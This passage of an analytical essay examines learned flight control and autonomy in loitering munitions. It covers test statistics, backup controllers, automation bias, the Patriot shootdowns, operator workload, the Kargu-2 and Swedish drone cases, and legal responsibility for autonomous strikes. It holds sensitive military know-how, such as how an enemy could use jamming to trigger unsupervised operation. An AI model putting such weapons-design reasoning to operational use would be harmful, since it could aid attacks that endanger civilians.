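or just under 5 percent. A team that sees no failures in 300 independent trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 flights without a failure.

Published drone studies rarely include close to this many flights. Ferede and colleagues made three successful flights with each controller, which can only rule out failure rates above 63 percent. The most reliable racing controller in Abu Dhabi succeeded on 38 of its 43 flights. If those flights were independent, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 4 to 25 percent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development or hardware problems, but an operator would still lose the aircraft.

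Each live attack test destroys a munition, so 300 tests would cost about $15 million even with the small Switchblade 300, at roughly $50,000 each. Engineers can test much of the flight control on reusable aircraft and run millions of simulated flights cheaply. But simulated flights only show how often the controller fails in the simulator. In the Delft experiment, a controller that could barely fly the real drone failed in 0.6 percent of simulated flights.

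The 1 percent limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If 297 of the 300 flights take place in light wind and three in a storm, the team has good evidence about light wind and almost none about storms. The trials must be independent too. Three hundred flights on one afternoon share weather, and often the same aircraft and camera, so they provide less evidence than 300 flights spread over a year.

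This problem is worse in war because the enemy helps choose the conditions. A civilian drone company can estimate how often its customers will fly in strong wind. But if an army discovers that a munition fails near a certain type of decoy, it will use more of those decoys, and the failure rate measured in tests will no longer apply.

Retraining also produces a different controller, so the earlier flights no longer directly measure its failure rate. The US retesting rules are therefore sensible.

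### Searching for failures automatically

Engineers can use software to search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) trained such a tester by reinforcement learning. Engineers first write rules for how the drone should behave. The tester then gives a simulated drone commands such as taking off or landing, observes what it does, and earns points when the drone breaks a rule. Over many attempts, the tester learns which sequences of commands lead the drone to break a rule.

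The automated tester found departures from expected behaviour in ArduCopter, a widely used autopilot for civilian drones, and four types of fault in the display software of a ground control station. Automated search can cover far more situations than a human tester, who usually needs several days to try a limited set.

The tester can detect only violations of written rules. If no rule requires a survey drone to land when it finishes, the tester gets no reward for finding that it never lands. The search also runs in a simulator, so it can miss real failures and find others that would never happen in flight. Because the tester is designed to look for failures, the number it finds is not an estimate of how often the drone will fail in normal use. If it finds none, the drone may still have failures that the search missed.

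Automated search works best as preparation for real flights. Engineers can repeat the worst situations it finds in simulation with a real aircraft, which is a better use of 50 expensive flights than repeating an easy route.

### A backup controller

Engineers can also accept that a learned controller will sometimes fail, and design the system to limit the damage. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally flies the aircraft while a simple program monitors it. If the aircraft reaches a set limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler, well-tested controller. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, explain that the main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

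It is difficult to choose how far from the edge of the permitted area the monitor should switch to the backup. Suppose a survey drone flies towards the edge at 15 metres per second, and the backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The drone needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus 3 metres if the handover takes 0.2 seconds, so the monitor must switch at least 25.5 metres before the edge. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs about 31 metres and would cross the edge if the monitor switched at 25.5 metres. A limit of 60 metres would be safer, but the drone could then hardly survey the edge of the site.

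The handover can itself cause problems, because the two controllers may be giving very different commands at that moment. Ramakrishna and colleagues reduced these problems on a small model car by gradually mixing the two controllers' commands. The car left its track 60 percent less often than with the learned controller alone. It still left the track sometimes, so the method suits only systems that can tolerate such errors.

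A backup also has weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025), a thesis on airliner-style autopilots, reports that conventional controllers perform much worse when ice or damage changes how an aircraft responds. A learned controller might also fail in those conditions. If the monitor and the backup use the same faulty accelerometer as the learned controller, all three may miscalculate the aircraft's position.

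The backup must also have somewhere safe to send the drone. A survey drone can hover or land, but many loitering munitions have fixed wings and cannot hover, and one that breaks off a dive still carries a warhead. Before launch, its users would have to choose a safe place for it to crash or a height at which it can circle.

Even with these weaknesses, a backup is useful for keeping an aircraft inside an area or above a minimum height, because software can check those limits with simple measurements. It is much less useful for preventing an attack on the wrong target, because a munition can stay within its speed, tilt and height limits while flying towards a bus.

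### Bad flying and wrong targets

Better flight control makes a loitering munition more likely to hit its target, even when the software or the operator has chosen the wrong one.

Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks, and in 2 percent of them a person or machine has chosen the wrong target. A munition that hits what it aims at 80 percent of the time will miss 200 times and destroy 16 wrong targets. If a learned controller raises the hit rate to 95 percent, the munition will miss only 50 times but destroy 19 wrong targets. The more accurate controller probably protects civilians if misses tend to land among houses, but it may harm more of them if misses tend to land in empty fields.

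The Dutch interceptor that chased a bird or another aircraft flew correctly but had the wrong target. If engineers had recorded that flight only as a "failure of the AI", they might have retrained the flight controller, which would not have helped. Test reports should therefore record separately whether the aircraft flew as commanded, whether the software identified the object correctly, and whether the operator made a mistake.

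When one network both interprets the camera images and flies the drone, errors in target recognition are harder to separate from errors in flight control. A recognition error directly changes how the drone moves, so investigators may be unable to tell which kind of error occurred. This is a good reason to keep the two functions in separate programs, even if a combined program flies slightly better.

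### Evidence that would settle the dispute

People disagree about whether learned flight control makes a drone less predictable, and researchers could largely answer this with civilian aircraft. They would fly the same aircraft with a learned controller and with a well-tuned conventional controller, changing neither controller during the trial. An independent group would choose the wind conditions, sensor faults and command interruptions without telling the developers in advance. The researchers would publish the simulator's predicted failure rates before the first flight.

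This would take many flights. If one controller fails on 1 percent of flights and the other on 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 flights with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer to detect a larger difference. If the learned controller failed no more often than the conventional one and the simulator predicted its failures well, there would be little reason to treat learned flight control as a special danger. If it failed in conditions where the simulator had predicted success, the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons would apply to flight control as well as to targeting.

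Such flights would not show whether software can tell a rocket launcher from a crane lorry, however many were run. That requires a separate comparison between software and human operators, on scenes the developers have never seen and under the same time limits. Militaries may already have some of this evidence, but the published flight tests are too small to provide it.

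## Whether an operator can control a weapon that acts within seconds

To refuse a bad attack, an operator needs enough time, good information about the target and its surroundings, an understanding of what the weapon will do next, and a working way to stop it. If any one of these is missing, the operator can lose control, even of a munition that flies well and recognises targets accurately. If a dive takes ten seconds and the operator needs three to notice a bus and react, seven seconds remain for the abort command to reach the munition and for the munition to turn away.

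The time an operator has depends on what the weapon is designed to do. Bode and Watts use the manufacturer's description of the Harop to identify four points at which its operator can exert control: setting the area where it waits, redirecting it in flight, inspecting the target before ordering an attack, and calling the attack off. The smaller Mini Harpy gives its operator less opportunity for control. Company officials describe it as a weapon for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and an operator who needs 20 seconds to check a target can't approve an attack on one that disappears after five.

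A person with good information can still make a bad decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he wants a person to make the final decision in ground combat. This works only if that person is willing to disagree with the software.

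### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to warn them about, compared with 97 percent for students who worked without it. Students followed the computer's recommendation about 65 percent of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

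Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested a decision closer to a drone operator's in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but the robot's advice reduced this to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

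These participants had only a fading memory to rely on, so they had some reason to defer to an adviser they believed competent. A trained operator with live video can look again. But the experiment weakens the case for one popular remedy, making operators judge the target before they see the software's assessment, because the participants did this and still changed their minds.

A heavy workload makes the problem worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what they called automation-induced complacency by asking people to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system at the same time. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people became poor at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. They noticed failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

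In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, while those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short introduction to AI could leave operators with worse judgment than no training.

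As the software becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. If one in 200 recommendations is wrong and an operator reviews 30 a day, the operator will see an error about once a week. After several days of correct recommendations, the operator can easily stop looking carefully. Commanders could insert false targets during training to keep operators alert, but this would be dangerous during real missions.

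### The Patriot shootdowns

Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, faced a similar problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

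The crew had about one minute to decide. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the fullest available picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been very dangerous if the object had been a missile.

On 2 April another Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The commander had the authority to prevent the attack but did not understand that the order would cause it.

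A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With so many encounters, even a very rare error was likely to occur eventually. The board recommended more operator involvement.

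Automation also helped the Patriots engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and hit at least eight. A crew that took several minutes over every decision could not have done this. The Patriot cases therefore support slower decisions when friendly aircraft are common and missiles are rare, but they are weak evidence against automated defence in general.

### Twelve drones and one operator

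Suppose one operator supervises twelve munitions. Each asks for approval every two minutes, and a proper check takes 20 seconds:

12 munitions ÷ 2 minutes = 6 requests per minute

6 requests × 20 seconds = 120 seconds of work per minute

The operator has only 60 seconds in each minute, so half the requests go unchecked or each one gets 10 seconds.

Six munitions would take up all of the operator's time. Even five would cause delays, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 seconds before the operator starts to look at a request. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost 700 metres in that time. With three munitions, the average wait falls to 10 seconds.

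Companies and armed forces envisage more drones per operator. The drone software company Auterion says that one operator in a Florida demonstration commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. At the rate in the example, three munitions would leave 40 seconds for each request. According to Bode and Watts, WB Group, which makes the Warmate, claims that one person can effectively control ten, which would leave 12 seconds. Sweden's defence minister describes a system that lets one soldier control up to 100 small drones (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). If all 100 were armed and made requests at the same rate, the operator would have 1.2 seconds for each.

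These calculations depend on how often the munitions find something. Drones searching an empty desert might make one request an hour, and an operator could supervise many of them. But requests tend to arrive at the same time, because when one drone detects a convoy, its neighbours can see it too. The operator's average workload over a mission can therefore look manageable even if ten requests arrive at once.

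An army could assign more operators, give the software a shorter list of targets, or let unanswered requests expire. Each of these options reduces the military advantage of a large swarm. According to Janes, the plan at a British test of eight drones in April 2026 was for AI to control the swarm in real operations and for people to decide on lethal force. This plan is hard to assess without knowing how many decisions each person would have to make. An official of the US National Drone Association told DefenseScoop (2026) that higher levels of command could face swarms of hundreds or more, and that people would have to solve the problem in the field and not "on paper or powerpoint".

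### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts looked for evidence that automation had already weakened operators' control. They studied 24 models of loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten states, including eight models from Israel and four from the United States. The sample covered established producers and newer ones such as Turkey, and included weapons used in combat and a few that never entered service. It left out Iranian models such as the Shahed 136. They collected public information on how each weapon moves and selects targets, then examined the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in more detail.

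Bode and Watts concluded that automation appears to have reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks. An operator who once searched for a target and aimed at it may now only approve one that the software has found. They argue that this can make the job "simultaneously minimal and more complex", because the operator has less to do but must understand what the software can recognise and where it is likely to fail.

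The conclusion is plausible, but Bode and Watts did not measure it. They did not time operators or count how often operators rejected a target, and much of their information came from manufacturers. They also did not measure the decline in control against any earlier weapon. Someone approving the software's suggestions may have less control than the operator of a remotely piloted drone, but may have more than a mortar crew firing at coordinates, because the camera shows the target and the attack can often still be stopped.

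The study also counts eight models as mainly anti-armour and 13 as mainly anti-personnel, but its own lists contain nine and 12. This mistake does not affect the argument about human control, but it is a reason to treat the study as a careful survey of public claims rather than a precise measurement.

Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. So if operators have less control than before, much of the change is due to older kinds of automation, which a rule that covered only machine learning would not address.

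### The Kargu-2 in Libya

It is unclear whether the Kargu-2 attacked anyone in Libya without human supervision, partly because the UN panel's 2021 report can be read in more than one way. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" and described "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

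The panel described how the weapons had been programmed, but it identified no strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, and no person killed in such a strike. Many news reports nevertheless presented the episode as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. "Remotely engaged" could describe an attack by a human pilot, and a munition can work without a data link if an operator chose the target before losing contact. The word "find" suggests more autonomy than this, but the panel did not publish flight records that would show whether a weapon chose its own target.

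The manufacturer, STM, replied that missions were "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle" (quoted in Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering munitions*). STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode and "deep learning" algorithms, which does not contradict its reply, since an army can buy a weapon with such a mode and never switch it on. STM also had a commercial reason to make each statement, first to sell an advanced product and later to avoid a scandal.

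The case is good evidence that manufacturers sell weapons whose autonomy outsiders cannot check. It does not establish that an autonomous attack took place.

### A Swedish drone chooses its target

A test in Sweden in January 2026 provides clearer evidence of what the technology can do. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small BAE Systems drone with onboard AI from Scaleout Systems detected several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was not a loitering munition, because it dropped its weapon instead of flying into the target, but its software performed the same search and selection.

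Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. People also defined and started the mission, and a pilot stood by but did not need to intervene. Within the mapped area, the software chose the target, a decision an operator normally makes.

The drone did its calculations on board, so in principle it did not need a radio link, but the link stayed connected during the test and the pilot could have taken over. The test therefore shows that small aircraft can carry software for selecting targets, but not how the system would behave under jamming. A large armoured vehicle on a snowy range is also much easier to identify than a truck among other traffic. The public account describes one successful strike but omits the number of attempts, decoys and civilian vehicles, so readers cannot work out an error rate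 from it.

### How Ukraine uses autonomy

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in Ukraine can analyse video, track targets and navigate the last stretch of a flight, but typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Automation is most commonly used to complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Trench Art reports that short-range explosive drones began using AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes these mid-range drones as a way to attack Russian logistics behind the front.

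If the operator has already selected the target, this guidance preserves that choice. When the link fails five seconds before impact, the operator loses only the chance to call off the attack in the final five seconds.

The question is harder for groups of drones. Ukrainian forces use software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups, typically of three drones. A person marks the area, and the drones work out among themselves when and how to strike, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article, adds that the operator orders the strikes and can abort them. Swarmer says that a human authorises the final strike, UNITED24 Media reports.

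That is a company claim, and "authorises" could mean several things. The operator might inspect each vehicle just before a drone hits it, or might approve an attack on a trench line and let the drones select which part to hit and when. Approving an area is more like setting limits before launch than like approving each target.

GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of Ukrainian drones hit their targets, and that AI could raise this to 80 percent. The 80 percent figure is a forecast, not a result from combat. A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one.

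Some manufacturers have withheld automatic firing for practical reasons. DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it offers no automatic firing mode because it fears the software would confuse Ukrainian and Russian soldiers, who may wear the same uniform, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The company says it could enable automatic firing once it has more experience. Its restraint depends on the risk to its own side's troops, so it may not last if the software improves, and it offers less protection to civilians.

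### Approval, veto and limits before launch

An army can require an operator to approve each strike, let the operator veto strikes, or set limits before launch and let the weapon act within them, but these methods fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | If the operator is overloaded | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether to attack this target now | The weapon loses opportunities to attack | The weapon cannot attack |
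| Veto | Whether to stop this attack | Attacks go ahead unchecked | Attacks go ahead unless a lost link cancels them |
| Limits before launch | The area, the time and the types of target | Little changes, because nobody reviews each attack | The limits still apply |

Approval is the safest of the three for civilians because the weapon does not attack if the operator fails to respond. Its weakness is that it puts the operator under pressure. A commander who loses half of a swarm's opportunities to attack has a strong reason to demand faster approvals, and a ten-second check on a screen can become a formality.

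With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. In the example of twelve munitions, half of the attacks would go ahead without a proper check, and the operator might not know which half. A veto is therefore much harder to justify for a munition that searches for vehicles on a road than for defence against incoming missiles.

Limits set before launch avoid the problem of load, because the commander can think about them for hours. Their value depends on how strict they are. Suppose the software would mistake a certain kind of crane lorry for a rocket launcher, and one such lorry crosses the search area every five hours on average. If the lorries arrive at random, the chance that at least one appears during the mission is

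1 − e^(−0.2 × hours in the air)

Bode and Watts give flight times of 15 minutes to six hours for current anti-personnel models. The table uses that range for the example, on the assumption that halving the area halves the number of lorries.

| Time in the air | Full area | Half the area |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 18% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 45% |

The same munition with the same software can therefore be fairly safe on one mission and very dangerous on another. The risk also depends on which types of target it may attack. If it is limited to active air-defence radars, a crane lorry should not trigger an attack.

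Stricter limits also make the weapon less useful, because a munition that searches a smaller area for less time is less likely to find a real launcher. The calculation works only if the commander knows roughly how often the lorries pass, and an estimate based on last week's traffic may be wrong if people are fleeing the town.

An army can combine these arrangements. Bode and Watts recommend limits on time and area together with "real-time, direct human assessment" of each target. The limits would reduce the number of requests, giving the operator more time for each one. In the example of twelve munitions, a target list that removed two-thirds of the requests would cut the operator's work from 120 seconds per minute to 40.

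### When the link is lost

Control is hardest when a munition loses its radio link before anyone has approved a target, because its users can then rely only on decisions they made before launch.

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that those decisions can be enough for human control. In their view, a commander who studies an empty stretch of desert and lets a munition attack only tanks there for 20 minutes has made a serious decision about using force. Artillery crews also lose control of a shell once they fire it. In the Swedish test, a person chose the area and the mission, so on this view the drone only carried out that person's decisions.

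Critics reply that the commander has approved a description of a target rather than a specific attack. An artillery crew aims at a place it has already chosen, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A loitering munition may strike much later, at a place nobody has chosen, after the tank's crew has begun to surrender. A person watching might notice the surrender, but the limits on area, time and target type would still permit the attack.

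Each answer is convincing for some missions. An operator can add little during a search for active radars at sea that lasts a few minutes, but a great deal during an hours-long search for trucks near a town, because trucks have civilian uses and the people around them move. The case for relying on limits set before launch is strongest when the weapon strikes soon after launch and the target is distinctive. Critics have the better case as the delay grows or the target becomes less distinctive.

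Designers could limit what the weapon is allowed to do when its link to the operator fails. It could finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected, but not choose a new one. This would keep the main benefit of the guidance that Ukraine uses against jamming. It would also avoid a danger of the opposite design, in which losing the link frees the munition to choose targets alone. With that design, an enemy could use a jammer to decide when and where the weapon operates without supervision.

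## Whether existing law assigns responsibility for an autonomous strike

If a munition loses its radio link, chooses a target by itself and destroys a bus, a court may have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. That depends mainly on what particular people knew and intended. The responsibility of the state that launched the munition is a separate matter. The state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict anyone for it.

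### Duties at launch and at the moment of attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but customary law imposes the same basic duties on them.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. If attackers are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must assume that the person is one, and a similar presumption protects houses and schools. A commander can partly comply at launch by choosing a suitable weapon and search area, but doubt about a particular vehicle arises only when the munition finds it. An unsure gunner can hold fire at that point, while a munition does so only if its recognition software scores the vehicle below a threshold. The engineer who set that threshold may not have known where the army would use the weapon.

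Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, depends on what the commander expected. A commander who made a reasonable forecast does not break the rule just because more people die than expected. But the forecast must cover the munition's whole time in the air. If an attack would be unacceptable at some point in the flight, such as when a column of refugees reaches the road, the commander must shorten the mission or have someone reassess the situation.

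The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel continues until impact, but the protocol does not specify who must do it, and people who are not monitoring the attack cannot notice a reason to cancel. A commander might argue that no duty to cancel arose because the communications link to the munition had failed. That argument is weak if the army could have waited or used a munition with a more reliable link, because the duty to minimise civilian harm through the choice of weapons and tactics applied before launch. The argument is stronger if neither option was feasible.

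All three duties therefore bind the commander at launch, and anyone who can still affect the attack must keep applying them. They never bind the munition, because the rules "impose obligations on persons", according to the US military's law of war manual, quoted in Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). The difficult case is when circumstances change after launch and nobody can see or respond to the change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that letting a machine decide whether to cancel an attack calls the law's basic assumptions into question.

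### When a retrained weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. According to ICRC guidance, reviewers need to consider only normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A munition might pass for use against warships at sea but fail for use against trucks near a town. The army would then have to make sure its commanders knew this limit.

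The protocol prescribes no procedure for reviews, and only a handful of states are known to conduct them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) described the procedures of nine countries, including the United States. If a munition chooses its own targets, reviewers also have to examine whether its software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, a judgment they can leave to the soldier when they review a rifle.

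The ICRC considers that an existing weapon needs a new legal review if a modification alters its function. This rule is hard to apply to software. An army could not keep up with weekly updates if it treated every retraining as a new weapon, but if it ignored retraining, it would soon be using software that no lawyer had examined. A sensible test is whether the change could make the weapon more dangerous to civilians or harder to stop.

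Learned flight control can matter legally even when a person chooses every target, because retraining can reduce users' ability to cancel an attack. Suppose a flight controller can break off a dive up to two seconds before impact. Engineers retrain it, and the new version is more accurate in wind but dives more steeply and can break off only up to five seconds before impact. An operator who orders the munition to turn away from a bus with four seconds left would have succeeded with the old version but fails with the new one.

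Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review. Each review would have to cover everything the weapon might learn before the next one, and two munitions that started out identical could behave differently after a few missions. In a briefing, Article 36 (2016) suggests that reviews continue automatically after deployment and start again when new evidence of harm appears. One mistaken strike on a tractor would then reopen the review for every munition with the same software.

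### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that autonomous weapons could leave nobody who can fairly be blamed for a war crime. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. In his view, enemies' lives matter enough that someone should answer for taking them, and grieving relatives deserve to know who made the decision and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible for the deaths they cause.

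He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who might be to blame:

- **The programmers:** they are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
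- **The commander:** an artillery officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. If the machine really does, punishing the commander means punishing someone for a decision that he or she did not control.
- **The machine:** punishment makes sense only if the machine can suffer in a way that moves people. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.

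Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who is blamed.

The argument is much stronger for the machine Sparrow imagines than for current loitering munitions. He writes that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A munition with fixed recognition software and a learned flight controller is closer to these, because it has no aims of its own and people chose its target descriptions, search area and flight time. Robillard makes a broader version of this objection in the Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concluding that there are no killer robots, "just us". Schulzke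 argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

These replies show that people made the important decisions, but not that any of them deserves blame for a particular death. An artillery officer knows roughly how far shells scatter, but a commander using an autonomous weapon may know only how often its recognition software failed in tests. The comparison with artillery therefore works best when the army ran those tests in conditions similar to those of the strike. For current weapons, much of Sparrow's responsibility gap is a lack of knowledge, which better testing could reduce.

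A general could also agree in advance to take responsibility for everything a weapon does. This would give victims' relatives someone to blame, and the general could hardly call it unfair after volunteering. But a criminal court would still need proof of what the general knew.

### Criminal guilt

A commander who deliberately kills civilians with an autonomous weapon is as guilty as one who does so with a rifle. Carelessness is much harder to prosecute because the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which includes knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects courts to put more weight on whether the risk was foreseeable. She found no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so this remains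 a prediction.

Command responsibility seems to offer an easier way to assign responsibility. Under this doctrine, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders could be liable for system errors they should have foreseen. They would extend this liability to developers and procurement officers. They write mainly about software that recommends targets for people to approve.

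Spadaro argues that the doctrine does not fit weapons because it concerns authority over people, who can understand orders and fear punishment. It also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. Scharf and Bazzy accept that only humans can face discipline. Spadaro is more convincing about the law as it stands, while Scharf and Bazzy are proposing how judges could develop it. Oddly, under their proposal, the same careless mistake could be a war crime if a commander made it with a drone but not with a howitzer.

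Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends munitions into a crowded market, a superior who finds out and does nothing can be guilty too.

Developers could be to blame if they hid that their software mistakes tractors for tanks. But prosecutors would have to connect the developers' work to a strike that might happen years later, after other people had labelled images, retrained the software and approved its use. Bo says the law is unsettled on when programmers, or the officials who carry out legal reviews, could be criminally responsible. National laws on negligence may suit such cases better than the law of war crimes.

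The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, argues that this gap is not new. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so in Heller's view autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap. Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare the gap for autonomous weapons with the one for human soldiers, partly because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors.

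Requiring human approval does not guarantee that the right person gets the blame. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She also quotes a press report that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. Someone who approves attacks this way is an obvious defendant, but may have had less influence over them than the people who designed the system or set the pace.

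### The state's duty to answer

A state can generally be held responsible without anyone finding a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, states are responsible for everything members of their armed forces do, and a state that violates the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands". In 2022 the expert group on autonomous weapons under the CCW, the UN weapons convention, agreed that every wrongful act by a state involving such weapons "entails international responsibility of that State", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft, adds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not identify which person is responsible.

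If a commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it broke no rule and owes no compensation. Victims also usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts for what its armed forces did in a war. Families may therefore receive no compensation even when the state that launched the weapon is known.

### The tanks that scattered

It can be difficult to decide who chose a target. In Just Security, Noah Tan gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Tan writes that if the drones then hunted the tanks one by one, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the drones then broke the law.

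Suppose the tanks can cross the countryside at 30 kilometres per hour. In the 20 minutes since reconnaissance aircraft saw them, each could have moved 10 kilometres, so the area that might contain them is

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

If the drones take another ten minutes to arrive, the area grows to about 707 square kilometres. The commander judged the risk to civilians in one field, but the drones might now search several villages.

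International humanitarian law does not forbid attacking tanks one at a time, since a tank is a military target wherever it is. This holds even if hunting tanks this way makes the drones autonomous weapons under the US definition.

The commander's order should determine whether the drones may continue. If it covered only the formation in that field, they should request new approval or abandon the attack. If it covered every tank of that model within five kilometres until three o'clock, the commander chose to let them search for targets and had to consider civilians throughout an area of about 79 square kilometres. In the worst case, the order does not mention moving targets and the software keeps searching by default, so the person who chose that default effectively made the decision without having seen the field.

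The protocol also prohibits bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town or village as a single target. Sending one drone to each tank differs from such a bombardment, but the same reasoning suggests that approval to attack a formation in an open field should not cover ten tanks parked among houses.

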